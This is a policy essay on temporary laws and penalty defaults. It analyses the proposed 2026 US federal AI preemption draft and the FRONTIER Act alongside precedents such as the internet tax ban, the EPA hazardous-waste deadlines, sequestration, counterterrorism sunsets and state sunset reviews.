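On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Unlike the moratorium, the draft would impose federal duties in exchange for limits on the states. It would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", but they could still regulate how people deploy and use AI.

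Section 111 would require the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers of frontier models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents. Section 112 would require the largest developers to hire a licensed private auditor to check every six months whether they were complying and whether their precautions were adequate. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the draft would not let any federal agency veto a model's release.

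Both sections, and the preemption clause in Section 121, would end three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. So would the federal centre that licenses the auditors. They would not all start together, however. If the draft had become law on 1 January 2027, the main dates would have been these:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Preemption begins |
| 30 June 2027 | Deadline for the government to open its channel for incident reports |
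| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for developers' frameworks and first auditors; first report to Congress |
| 1 January 2029 | Second report to Congress |
| 1 January 2030 | Preemption, both sets of duties and the federal centre end |

Preemption would therefore last three years, while the public might get only two years of frameworks and audits. California has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026. Under the draft, a company could take its framework down during 2027 without breaking state or federal law. Most would probably leave theirs up, but the draft could easily have closed this gap by starting preemption on the day the federal duties began.

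The draft also leaves unclear which state laws it would suspend. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) expects laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots to survive. Bullock is less sure, because some child safety laws may require a company to change how it trains its model. No existing preemption law uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", and courts have often looked at what a state law does rather than how its drafters described it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that California could not get around federal slaughterhouse rules by banning the sale of the meat instead.

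Courts might need most of the three years to settle this. In the meantime, fear of a lawsuit would probably lead some legislators to drop bills that the draft didn't forbid.

### The day after expiry

Because each section has its own expiry clause, Congress could renew some and let others lapse.

| What Congress does | Federal duties | State laws on AI development | Who gains from further delay |
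|---|---|---|---|
| Lets both lapse | End | Apply again | States that want their own rules |
| Renews only the duties | Continue | Apply again | Supporters of stricter rules |
| Renews only preemption | End | Stay suspended | Developers |
| Renews both | Continue | Stay suspended | Anyone content with the 2026 terms |

The best reason to give the limits on state laws and the federal audit requirements the same end date is that each side loses something if both lapse. Developers have to follow several state laws again. New York and Illinois, for example, require them to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while the federal draft generally allows 15 days. Supporters of strict rules lose the federal audits. Illinois also requires audits, but its law doesn't license auditors or let an agency write detailed rules for them. Bullock expects auditors there to compete by being easy on the companies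 that pay them.

If Congress renews only the duties, developers must obey both federal and state rules. They would need a new vote to restore preemption, while their opponents would not need to act. If Congress renews only preemption, developers have no federal duties and no state laws on development to follow. This would be close to the 2025 moratorium, but limited to laws on development.

Renewing only the preemption or only the federal duties would probably be hard, since the side that lost out could usually block the bill in the Senate. But a must-pass spending bill might still renew one without the other. The drafters could prevent the worst mismatch by adding a sentence that ends preemption whenever the federal duties end.

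Suspended state laws would probably revive without a new vote, although the draft does not address this. In a similar case, *Tua v. Carriere* (1886), the Supreme Court held that a national bankruptcy law had only suspended Louisiana's insolvency law, which applied again once Congress repealed the federal law. A state that had repealed its AI law in the meantime would have to pass it again.

The legal effect of laws that states pass during the freeze is harder to predict. A state could probably pass a law in 2029 that takes effect in 2030, after the freeze expires, but someone would likely challenge it. The draft forbids states to "establish" a law on AI development, which might cover even a law that takes effect after expiry. However, in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) the Supreme Court held that Congress can't order state legislatures not to pass laws.

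A lapse would also leave some federal matters unsettled. Under a general US statute, the government can still collect penalties for violations committed before a temporary law expired. However, the requirement to keep audit records for five years is in Section 112, which expires after three. An auditor could apparently delete the records the day after expiry, before anyone had sued over what they contained. Section 112 also protects auditors from most lawsuits, and it is unclear whether that protection would apply to suits filed after the lapse.

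### Two earlier limits that did not end on time

In 1998 Congress stopped states and cities from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. The Internet Tax Freedom Act also barred taxes that treated online commerce worse than other commerce, but let states that already taxed internet access continue. A commission was meant to use the time to propose a lasting policy. It couldn't reach the two-thirds majority it needed for formal recommendations, and Congress began extending the ban:

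| Became law | Ban runs until |
|---|---|
| 21 October 1998 | 21 October 2001 |
| 28 November 2001 | 1 November 2003 |
| 3 December 2004 | 1 November 2007 |
| 31 October 2007 | 1 November 2014 |
| 19 September 2014 | 11 December 2014 |
| 16 December 2014 | 1 October 2015 |
| 30 September 2015 | 11 December 2015 |
| 18 December 2015 | 1 October 2016 |
| 24 February 2016 | No end date |

Stopgap budget laws also extended the ban for a few days in December 2014 and again in December 2015. Before that, the ban had lapsed twice, for over five weeks in 2001 and for 13 months from November 2003. The 2004 law applied retroactively to the start of the second gap, so a state that had introduced a tax during that gap could not count on keeping the money.

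The repeated deadlines gave some leverage to senators who wanted a separate law letting states collect sales tax from out-of-state online retailers, and they tried to tie the two measures together. In 2016 Congress made the ban permanent as part of a trade bill, without the sales tax law, so the senators no longer had a deadline to use as leverage. Two years later the Supreme Court gave states most of what they wanted, but Congress never passed the law.

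Supporters of federal AI duties could lose their leverage in the same way if preemption becomes permanent. Developers need their votes to extend temporary preemption, but would no longer need them for a permanent one, so the supporters would have to bargain over another bill that developers want.

The other precedent limits a federal agency rather than the states. A 2004 law barred the Federal Aviation Administration from setting safety rules for passengers on commercial spaceflights, unless a design or practice had already caused a death, a serious injury or a close call. The agency could still protect people on the ground. Passengers had to be told the risks and accept them in writing. Congress originally set the limit at eight years:

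| Became law | Limit runs until |
|---|---|
| 23 December 2004 | 23 December 2012 |
| 14 February 2012 | 1 October 2015 |
| 30 September 2015 | 1 April 2016 |
| 25 November 2015 | 1 October 2023 |
| 30 September 2023 | 1 January 2024 |
| 26 December 2023 | March 2024 |
| 8 March 2024 | May 2024 |
| 16 May 2024 | 1 January 2028 |

Supporters argued that regulators needed experience before they could write sensible rules. Regular passenger flights did not begin until 2021, so supporters could still make that argument each time the limit came up for renewal. A pilot died in a test flight in 2014, and Congress extended the limit by nearly eight years the following autumn.

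Lack of experience would be a weaker excuse for AI, because millions of people use a new model within weeks of its release. Developers could instead argue that the technology had changed too much for the evidence to still apply.

Both limits lasted far longer than Congress first provided for, and most of the later extensions were part of larger budget, aviation or trade bills. That is reason to doubt that a three-year limit on state AI laws would end after three years. But neither earlier limit came with duties that expired on the same day. Internet companies could ask for another extension of the tax ban without accepting any new rules, whereas developers seeking renewal of the AI draft would have to bargain over audits. Both limits are also known for being extended, so they can't show how often temporary limits are extended.

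### The case for a deadline and the case against it

The sponsors have mostly argued for a single national standard and have said less about why it should end after three years. In an article quoted by DLA Piper, Obernolte and Trahan wrote that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough". Erin Houchin, one of their Republican supporters, came closest to defending the deadline when she said the bill "ensures Congress remains engaged as this technology continues to evolve" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

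A deadline is defensible here because Congress finds it hard to pass any AI law and, without an end date, might not return to this one for decades. If both sides would lose something when the law expires, they have a reason to negotiate. The draft would also give Congress evidence in time by requiring the head of the federal centre to recommend changes every year, starting in January 2028. The first report would contain few audit results, but the second would come a year before expiry in the example above. The French and European surveillance laws leave legislators only about two or three months between report and expiry.

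Bullock nevertheless thinks this draft would do more harm than good, partly because he worries that the rules of 2026 could stay in force "indefinitely", even if more capable models needed stricter ones. This could happen despite the end date, because it is usually easier to renew the old text as a deadline approaches than to agree on a better one, as the short extensions of the US cyber law showed. The Commerce Department could update some of the rules in the meantime, but its power to do so would also end after three years.

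Bullock's more important objection is that the states would lose the laws they would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. State legislatures have found it much easier to pass AI laws than Congress has, and he expects them to go further as the risks become harder to deny. He thinks AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, possibly within two. If so, a temporary limit could cover the years when new rules would matter most.

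Some states would also need time to pass new laws. The Texas legislature normally meets only in odd-numbered years, so if the federal limits expired in January 2030, its next regular session would begin in January 2031.

I would give this second objection more weight than the first. The old rules become entrenched only if Congress keeps renewing them, whereas the states lose three years even if preemption ends on time.

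A short deadline also weakens the federal side of the bargain. An auditing firm would have to get a licence and hire specialists for a market that might last only two years. The federal centre would be recruiting experts for an office scheduled to close. Bullock considers building the government's expertise one of the strongest reasons for a federal law, and that takes longer than a few months.

Other critics thought the draft required too little of developers, and that an expiry date wouldn't make up for this. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

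### The bill that followed

On 23 July 2026 Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks. States could still regulate the use of AI and protect children. Bullock had written that this kind of trade, in which federal rules replace only the state rules on the same subject, would be "a very reasonable compromise".

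The new bill seems to have dropped the three-year limit on preemption. The sponsors' summary of the bill, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), gives no end date for preemption. The omission is probably deliberate, because their summary of the June draft, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, did mention the three years. Neither summary gives an end date for the duties, but this is weaker evidence that the duties are now permanent, because the June draft contained end dates for them that its summary left out.

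If preemption is now permanent, states lose fewer laws but can't expect to get those powers back. Supporters of stricter rules would need Congress to pass a new law. One of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, called the bill "only the first step", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Without a deadline, nothing would force Congress to act again.

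The bill would let a new Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that determine which companies the law covers. Going by the summary, the official could not lower those thresholds, so if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to those models.

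Congress has made little visible progress on the bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced and nothing after that. Unless both houses pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January, it will die and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the new Democratic majorities could bring a federal standard without ending the differences between states.

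The bill does include expiry dates for emergency orders. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewing a final order would require a new finding of danger. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. If officials did nothing, the model would become available again, unlike under the June export order.

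## Defaults written to force a decision

If the June draft had become law, both sides would have lost something when it expired. Some laws go further and set a deliberately unwelcome default, called a penalty default, so that someone will act before it takes effect.

The idea comes from contract law. People who sign a contract usually leave some points open, and courts often fill the gaps with whatever most people would have agreed to. In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes instead supply a term that at least one party would not want. Under American sales law, for example, a court can set a reasonable price if the contract omits one, but it won't enforce a contract that omits the quantity. The parties can write down a quantity in seconds, while a court would struggle to work out what they intended.

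A penalty default can also make someone share information. In *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), an English mill stood idle because a carrier was late in delivering its broken crankshaft for copying. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because the carrier had not known that the mill depended on the shaft. Under this rule, a miller who wants full compensation has to tell the carrier what a delay would cost, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

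### The hazardous-waste deadlines of 1984

In 1976 the US Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 18 months to write regulations on hazardous waste. The agency took four to seven years, and issued some of them only under court order. Congress responded in 1984 by setting 76 new deadlines, according to GAO's *New Approach Needed to Manage the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors. Eight of the deadlines had a "hammer", a restriction that would take effect automatically if the agency was late. Porter (1986), EPA's head of hazardous waste, described the hammers as typically "more draconian" than the agency's normal requirements.

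The best-known hammers concerned waste that companies put in landfills, open ponds and other sites on land. EPA had to set treatment standards, and companies could then dispose of waste that met them. If EPA had no standard ready in time, the law banned land disposal of that waste. As Hill (1991), in *An Overview of RCRA*, explains, the ban would have covered even waste that a company had already treated to a level EPA might have accepted. For two of the five deadlines, Congress chose a milder fallback:

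| Deadline | Wastes | If EPA had set no standard |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November 1986 | Certain solvents and dioxins | Ban |
| 8 July 1987 | Wastes with high levels of cyanide, certain metals and other toxic substances, and strong acids | Ban |
| 8 August 1988 | First third of the other listed wastes | Restrictions |
| 8 June 1989 | Second third | Restrictions |
| 8 May 1990 | All remaining wastes, including any left over from 1988 and 1989 | Ban |

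The restrictions are in Title 42 of the U.S. Code. A company could still use a landfill or pond if the site met the requirements for new facilities, which generally meant two liners and a leak collection system. The company also had to certify that it had looked for treatment and found no other practical option.

Hill, a lawyer at EPA, writes that the agency issued all its treatment standards on time, and credits the hammers. But the agency left much of the work until the end. The final rule, which EPA (1990) announced on the day of the last deadline, covered 349 listed wastes. Two years earlier, the whole list had contained only about 455. The agency had not set standards for many of the wastes due in 1988 and 1989, and had let the milder restrictions apply to them. It seems to have found those restrictions tolerable but not the total ban, though the wastes it left until last may also have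 been harder to deal with.

The same law gave EPA a similar task with no hammer. When EPA added a waste to the list after 1984, it had six months to decide how companies could dispose of it, but nothing happened if the agency was late. EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program* says that the agency missed these deadlines until an environmental group sued. EPA then agreed in court to a schedule and issued the missing standards over several years in the 1990s. Six months was much less time than the agency had for the older wastes, so the lack of a hammer probably doesn't fully explain the delays.

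GAO's figures support this. By April 1988, EPA had met three of the four hammer deadlines that had passed, but only 24 of the 62 others. Even for the fourth, it had decided 147 of 150 requests to exempt particular wastes. But four deadlines are too few to prove much, and the hammers may have delayed EPA's other work.

### What the haste cost

EPA had limited money and staff, so it neglected some tasks to hurry others. GAO reported that about 2,500 facilities might need to clean up existing contamination, and that EPA had given this cleanup lower priority than the statutory deadlines. The head of EPA's solid waste office also suspended decisions on whether to list several other chemicals as hazardous waste. Comparing deadlines with and without hammers therefore overstates how much the hammers increased EPA's total output.

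It is harder to tell whether haste made the standards worse. In 1989 a federal appeals court accepted EPA's decision to base them on the best available treatment technology but told the agency to explain that choice better. EPA published a fuller explanation the following February. The agency also acknowledged that its 1990 standards relied on the information available and might need revision.

The same court ruled in 1992 that part of the 1990 rule was too weak. It let some companies, for instance, make a waste no longer flammable or corrosive without removing other toxic substances from it. Haste alone doesn't explain this weakness. Congress restored the 1990 approach for some of these wastes in the *Land Disposal Program Flexibility Act of 1996 (P.L. 104-119)*, so the dispute was at least partly about how strict the policy should be.

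The law also let EPA give companies up to two more years to comply if the country had too few treatment plants for a particular waste. The hammers could therefore force the agency to write its rules without forcing companies to use plants that did not yet exist. Because of this extension, the last rule took full effect only in May 1992.

Under the 1984 law, a delay could have left companies with nowhere to put their waste, so even those that disliked the planned rules had reason to want them on time. EPA would have taken much of the blame for the disruption. It could not move the deadlines itself, and Congress, which no longer trusted the agency, was unlikely to move them either.

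### The budget cuts of 2013

In summer 2011, House Republicans refused to raise the limit on federal borrowing without spending cuts. The Budget Control Act settled the dispute by raising the limit and creating a committee of six Republicans and six Democrats to reduce future deficits. If Congress did not approve at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years, automatic cuts would make up the difference from January 2013. The cuts would be split equally between defence, which Republicans were expected to protect, and other programmes, which Democrats were expected to protect.

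The committee gave up in November 2011. Congress later postponed the cuts by two months but still could not agree on a replacement. The cuts took effect on 1 March 2013 and reduced that year's spending by about $85 billion.

The threat failed mainly because each party disliked the cuts less than what the other wanted in exchange for avoiding them. Most Republicans refused to raise taxes, and Democrats would not cut large social programmes without higher taxes. The act also made the default easier for Democrats to accept by exempting Social Security and Medicaid and limiting the cut to Medicare payments to 2%. Many Republican members cared more about reducing government spending than about protecting the military budget, so the default gave them part of what they wanted.

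Timing made a deal even less likely. When the committee gave up, the cuts were still more than a year away, with a presidential election in between. Each party could hope the voters would strengthen its position.

Members of Congress also felt little of the harm themselves. One exception came in April 2013, when the Federal Aviation Administration put air traffic controllers on unpaid leave and flights began to run late. The delays affected members and many of their more influential constituents. Within about a week, Congress passed a bill that let the agency move money from elsewhere to keep the controllers at work. It passed no similar bill for preschools for poor children, which lost thousands of places that year.

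### When a penalty default works

A simple calculation shows what the waste law had and the budget law lacked. Suppose that accepting a deal costs one side 30 points and the default would cost it 50. If the default is certain to arrive, that side will accept the deal. If there is only an even chance, the expected cost of waiting is 25, so it will hold out. In general, a side gives way if

cost of the deal < chance that the default arrives × harm from the default

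This has to be true for everyone whose consent is needed. A default that is terrible for the public can still fail to move the negotiators if it does them little harm.

Making the default harsher doesn't always help. A harsher default would do more harm, but it can also be less likely to take effect, because everyone has more reason to postpone it. In an earlier budget law, passed in 1985, for example, Congress set yearly deficit targets backed by automatic cuts. When the targets became too hard to meet, Congress relaxed them in 1987 and replaced the system in 1990.

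A threat is therefore most credible when the people who must act cannot move the deadline. Congress could impose such a deadline on EPA but not on itself, because it can always amend its own laws. At most, it can make postponement embarrassing or slow.

The calculation also holds only if the task can be done in the time available. If good standards take three years to write and the deadline is in two, a harsh default will produce poor standards, serious disruption or a postponement like that of the AI Act's high-risk duties. EPA had between two and five and a half years for its main treatment standards, and could allow extra time where treatment plants were lacking.

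### The EU's fallback for general-purpose AI

The AI Act has a mild penalty default for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their developers must document the models and have a copyright policy, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice gives the details, and companies can follow it to show that they comply. If the code was not ready by 2 August 2025, or the EU's AI Office found it inadequate, Article 56(9) allowed the Commission to write common rules instead.

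The fallback, rules set by the Commission, was mainly a threat to developers, who could comment on the code and refuse to sign it but could not opt out of those rules. Publishers and safety groups also took part in the drafting, and those who wanted stricter requirements may have had less to fear from the fallback. They could have held out for it if the code had needed everyone's consent, but independent experts wrote the code and nobody else had a veto.

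The fallback was also uncertain. Under Article 56(9), the Commission "may" write common rules, so it could have done nothing. Any rules it did write would have had to go to a committee of national governments, which could have blocked them. The duties would still have applied, but without a code to explain them.

The experts published the code on 10 July 2025. They missed the Act's original deadline of 2 May, which carried no penalty, but finished three weeks before the 2 August deadline, which carried one. This fits the theory, although the developers' duties also began that day, which was reason enough to hurry. The Commission then found the code adequate, so it did not need its own rules.

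A finished code removes the threat even for companies that don't sign it. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. They still have to comply with the Act, but they can try to demonstrate compliance in other ways. The threat could arguably return if the AI Office later finds that the code no longer covers the risks of newer models.

### A ban on government AI until Congress approves

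A proposal from LawAI, a legal research organisation, has a much stricter default. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) suggests that Congress ban the federal government from using AI for certain purposes unless Congress has approved the particular system. The ban might cover criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the United States. Testing would remain legal, as would narrow AI systems that are unlikely to replace large numbers of officials.

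O'Keefe worries that AI systems could remove an important check on presidents. Civil servants can refuse an illegal order and have reason to fear prosecution if they obey it, but an AI system might simply obey. A government could, for example, build one that searches combined public and private records for crimes, then use it only against its opponents.

To use such a system, the president would have to send Congress a detailed plan, including test results, safeguards and a list of who could operate it. Congress could amend the plan before passing it as an ordinary law. It could also give the approval an end date.

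Under the ban, the president and the agencies would have to do without the system, and officials and suppliers who deliberately broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties. Congress would lose little by doing nothing, and the proposal sets no deadline for it to vote. The default therefore works more like the rule in *Hadley* than the waste law. The government knows far more than Congress about how its system works, and it would have to share that knowledge to get permission.

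However, Congress could block a useful system for unrelated reasons, such as to deny a president any success or to demand a concession on something else. O'Keefe acknowledges the risk of gridlock but considers congressional oversight indispensable. The article proposes a new office of AI experts in Congress, with separate staff for each party. The experts would help members understand a request but would not make them vote on it. Guaranteeing a vote within a couple of months would address gridlock more directly, but the decision might be rushed.

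Enforcement may be weaker than the penalties suggest. O'Keefe compares the penalties to those in the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not approved. Prosecutors answer to the president and appear never to have convicted anyone under that act. But a later administration could bring charges, and suppliers might be unwilling to take that risk.

A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is closer to the waste law. According to PYMNTS, it would bar developers from deploying advanced AI until their systems meet criteria set by a new federal office. If the office were late with its criteria, developers could be unable to release anything, so like the waste producers, they would want the rules on time. But the officials might feel less pressure than EPA did. A ban on waste disposal would soon have disrupted factories across the country, whereas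 a delay in new AI models would leave people with the ones they already use.

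## How often temporary measures become permanent

A penalty default works only if people expect it to take effect, and many people believe that temporary measures usually become permanent. Individual cases can't show whether that belief is true, because for every surveillance permission that legislators brought back, several others may have ended without anyone noticing.

Temporary measures that become permanent are hard to count because "permanent" can mean several things. Legislators may remove the end date, as Congress did with its ban on internet access taxes, or keep postponing it. They may also let the law lapse while the policy continues under another law or with funding that nobody has formally authorised.

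### US tax cuts

In 2001 Congress cut taxes under President George W. Bush and set nearly the whole law to expire at the end of 2010. The main reason was a budget rule. A special procedure lets a tax bill pass the Senate by simple majority, but the bill needs 60 votes if it would add to deficits beyond the years the budget covers. The 2001 law got 58. Congress used the same procedure in 2003 and 2017.

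| Tax cut | First end date | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax, 2001 | End of 2010 | Extended for two years, then made permanent except for the highest incomes |
| Repeal of the estate tax, 2001 | End of 2010 | The tax returned, at a lower rate than before 2001 |
| Dividends and capital gains, 2003 | End of 2008 | Extended twice, then made permanent with a higher rate for the highest incomes |
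| Individual taxes, 2017 | End of 2025 | Mostly made permanent in July 2025 |

Most of the Bush tax cuts became permanent, in the sense that Congress removed their end date. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group critical of the cuts, calculated that Congress kept 82% of them.

The end dates still affected the result. At the end of 2012, taxes were about to rise for nearly everyone. Neither party wanted that, but President Obama refused to extend the cuts for the highest earners. Congress passed the deal on 1 January 2013, hours after the cuts had expired. If the 2001 law had been permanent, Obama would have needed Republican votes to raise the top rate. Instead, the rate rose by default, and Republicans could describe their vote as a tax cut for everyone else.

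These laws were the main economic policy of the party in power, so they are a poor guide to temporary tax provisions in general. Congress also renews dozens of smaller provisions in batches. In December 2015 it took up about fifty that had expired, made roughly twenty permanent and extended most of the others for a few years. One of those made permanent was a credit for company research, which Congress had created in 1981 and renewed more than a dozen times.

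### Counterterrorism laws

Congress passed the PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with 16 surveillance provisions due to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent and set a new end date for the other two, which let investigators demand business records and keep monitoring a suspect who changed phones. It set the same end date for a related 2004 power to monitor a "lone wolf" with no known link to a foreign group.

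Congress kept extending these three powers for over a decade, although the government said it had never used the lone-wolf power. They lapsed on 15 March 2020. The House and Senate had passed different versions of a renewal, and the House dropped its vote on the Senate's version after President Trump threatened a veto. A savings clause let the FBI keep using the powers in investigations that had already begun. Congress had still not restored them when it renewed Section 702 in 2024.

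Two of the original 16 provisions ended, after more than 18 years. Other democracies have similar histories. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act of 1974 was meant to last six months, but Parliament renewed or re-enacted it until a permanent law replaced it a quarter of a century later. In Canada, powers of preventive arrest and compulsory questioning lapsed in 2007 after the House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against extending them, but Parliament brought them back in 2013. India repealed its 2002 terrorism act before the act's three years were up but moved many of its provisions into a permanent law, so the measure could be counted as either temporary or permanent.

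*The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* (Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues, 2020) reviews John Finn's and John Ip's case studies of temporary laws that restrict rights. Both found that legislatures often extended the laws without new information or further debate. When a law did end, it was often because political conditions had changed rather than because of the review that the end date was supposed to prompt.

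### Programmes with expired authorisations

Congress normally funds a programme in two steps. An authorisation of appropriations indicates how much money the programme should get and for how long, and a separate appropriation then provides the money. Congress often keeps appropriating money after the authorisation has expired.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) counts 1,447 authorisations that expired before the 2026 budget year. The office could link 512 of them to 2026 funding, which totalled $494 billion. Its *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2023* counted 1,108 expired authorisations, so the number has grown while the funding has stayed at roughly half a trillion dollars.

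In the Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024*, 49% of the expired authorisations had lapsed at least ten years earlier, the oldest in 1980. Most of the $516 billion appropriated that year for activities with expired authorisations went to a few large programmes, with 24 laws accounting for $470 billion.

Expiry dates were supposed to make the responsible committees look at programmes again, but these figures show that for hundreds of programmes this hasn't happened. They don't prove that government programmes never end, although people sometimes cite them as proof of that. The law that creates an agency usually has no end date, so the agency remains legal when the authorisation expires. House and Senate rules may let a member object to the unauthorised spending, but Congress has often waived them.

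The figures also can't show what share of programmes continue after their authorisations expire. The office couldn't identify funding for 935 of the expired authorisations in 2026. Some of those programmes may have ended, while others may draw on a larger pot of money that the budget doesn't break down. The office warns that its counts depend on analysts' judgement and that comparisons between years show only broad trends.

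Romer and Rosenthal feared that regular expiry would strengthen agencies, because legislators would approve too much to avoid a default of zero funding. Here the default was never really zero, because Congress could fund a programme even after its authorisation expired. As a result, the committees that write authorisations lost much of their leverage, and the agencies had little to fear from the expiry date.

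### States of emergency

Research on emergencies covers far more countries, but much of it doesn't measure how long emergencies last. Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If the risk in a normal year were 4%, for example, it would be 7% during an emergency.

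The outcome measured here is a decline in democracy, not how long an emergency lasts. An emergency could end on time and leave lasting damage, or continue for decades with little effect. Cause and symptom are also hard to separate, since governments tend to declare emergencies when a country is already in trouble. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney 2019), an earlier version of the paper, described emergencies as possibly both. Its estimate for the same number of countries and the same years was 59%, which suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the method of calculation.

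Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt come closer to measuring persistence in their book, which uses data on emergencies around the world. In *Introduction* (2024), they count at least 137 countries that declared an emergency between 1985 and 2019. The chapter *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2024) classifies 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful, either because the government declared the emergency improperly, broke the rules during it or continued it beyond the constitutional limit. So at most about 13% of the declarations ran over the limit, and probably fewer.

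That figure is low, but it leaves out emergencies that governments lawfully renew, which don't count as overruns however long they last. Israel declared an emergency in 1948, and its parliament, the Knesset, has extended it every year since. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* argues that these renewals have become routine.

In *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) examined how quickly institutional quality and the protection of civil liberties recovered after 850 emergencies. A fair share of countries recovered very rapidly. Recovery took longer where the constitution gives the executive more extra power in an emergency, and some countries may never have recovered in practice.

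In early May 2020, during the Covid pandemic, 99 countries were under a constitutional state of emergency. Autocracies had previously been more likely to break the rules, but Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found in *Covid and the Constitution* that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies during the pandemic. A democratic government therefore doesn't guarantee that the limits will hold.

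### Sunset reviews in the American states

Starting with Colorado in 1976, about three dozen American states passed laws that end public bodies on set dates unless the legislature renews them. Before each date, officials review whether the state still needs the body. Around a dozen states had dropped or suspended the reviews by 1990, partly because reviewing took so much work.

Texas has one of the most active systems, with about 130 agencies coming up for review, usually every 12 years. Since 1977 the state has abolished roughly 40 agencies and merged about 50 others or moved their work elsewhere. Many of the abolished agencies were tiny. An early example was the Pink Bollworm Commission, which dealt with a cotton pest. Large agencies nearly always survive, though often with changes to their powers or management.

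States without sunset laws close boards too, so some of the abolished bodies might have closed without the reviews. The number that would have is a better measure than the total abolished, but nobody can observe it.

### Texas in 2017

An end date can be useful to someone who wants something else, even when everyone expects legislators to extend it. In 2017, five Texas licensing bodies were due for renewal, including the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors. Nobody influential wanted to close the medical board.

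Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who controls the Senate's agenda, wanted two other bills passed, one restricting which public toilets transgender people could use and one limiting property tax increases. The House, under Speaker Joe Straus, was unwilling to pass the first and disagreed with the Senate about the second. In May a group of conservative House members killed the House's bill to renew the licensing bodies by using up the time before a deadline. Patrick held back the Senate's version.

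The regular session ended without a renewal and the next was not due until 2019, so Governor Greg Abbott called a special session for July. He put the renewal first and said he would add 19 other subjects once the Senate had passed it. Both chambers soon extended the five bodies for two years. The bill on toilets passed the Senate but never got a vote in the House, and the two chambers failed to agree on property tax.

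Patrick's tactic got him a special session but neither bill. The deadline could force legislators back to Austin because the governor was unwilling to let the boards close. Once there, they could renew the boards separately, which left Patrick with nothing to withhold.

Two years later the legislature failed to renew the board that licenses plumbers. Abbott kept it open until 2021 using emergency powers from Hurricane Harvey, which had hit Texas in 2017. He argued that the state still needed plumbers for rebuilding. Because the legislature didn't act, the decision fell to the governor.

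### Idaho in 2019

In Idaho the same thing happened to an entire body of regulation. The Idaho Governor's Office's *Idaho administrative rules republished* (2019) explains that all the state's administrative rules expire every 1 July unless the legislature extends them. Legislators had always extended them with a single "going-home" bill at the end of the session, but in April 2019 that bill failed. According to KOZE's *Majority of Idaho administrative rules slated to be kept published online*, the House wanted decisions on rules to require the agreement of both chambers instead of just one, and the Senate disagreed.

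Idaho's regulatory code had 736 chapters and at least 72,000 restrictions, according to the Idaho Governor's Office's *Governor Little outlines process to keep administrative rules in effect* (2019). It covered subjects including state fees, school standards and immunisation. Ballotpedia's *Idaho legislature repeals entire regulatory code (2019-2020)* describes the result as essentially a repeal, but the legislature had not voted to end any particular rule.

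Governor Brad Little had less than three months to prevent a gap. On 19 June his administration republished most of the code as "temporary and proposed" rules, which could take effect without a legislative vote. According to Idaho Education News' *Little republishes administrative rules* (2019), the republished code had 595 chapters, about 81% of the original number.

Almost a fifth of the chapters disappeared, far more than an ordinary review would remove in a year. The lapse doesn't explain the whole reduction, since some chapters may have been obsolete or merged into others, and Little had already ordered agencies to cut red tape before the bill failed. But after the lapse, an old rule survived only if someone in the administration decided it was worth printing again, whereas agencies could previously rely on the going-home bill to carry it forward.

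The bill's failure also let Governor Little choose which rules would continue, a power the legislature had not meant to give him. The House had wanted more control over rules for itself. A legislature that lets everything expire at once may leave the executive as the only body able to act in time.

### Rules that are interim only in name

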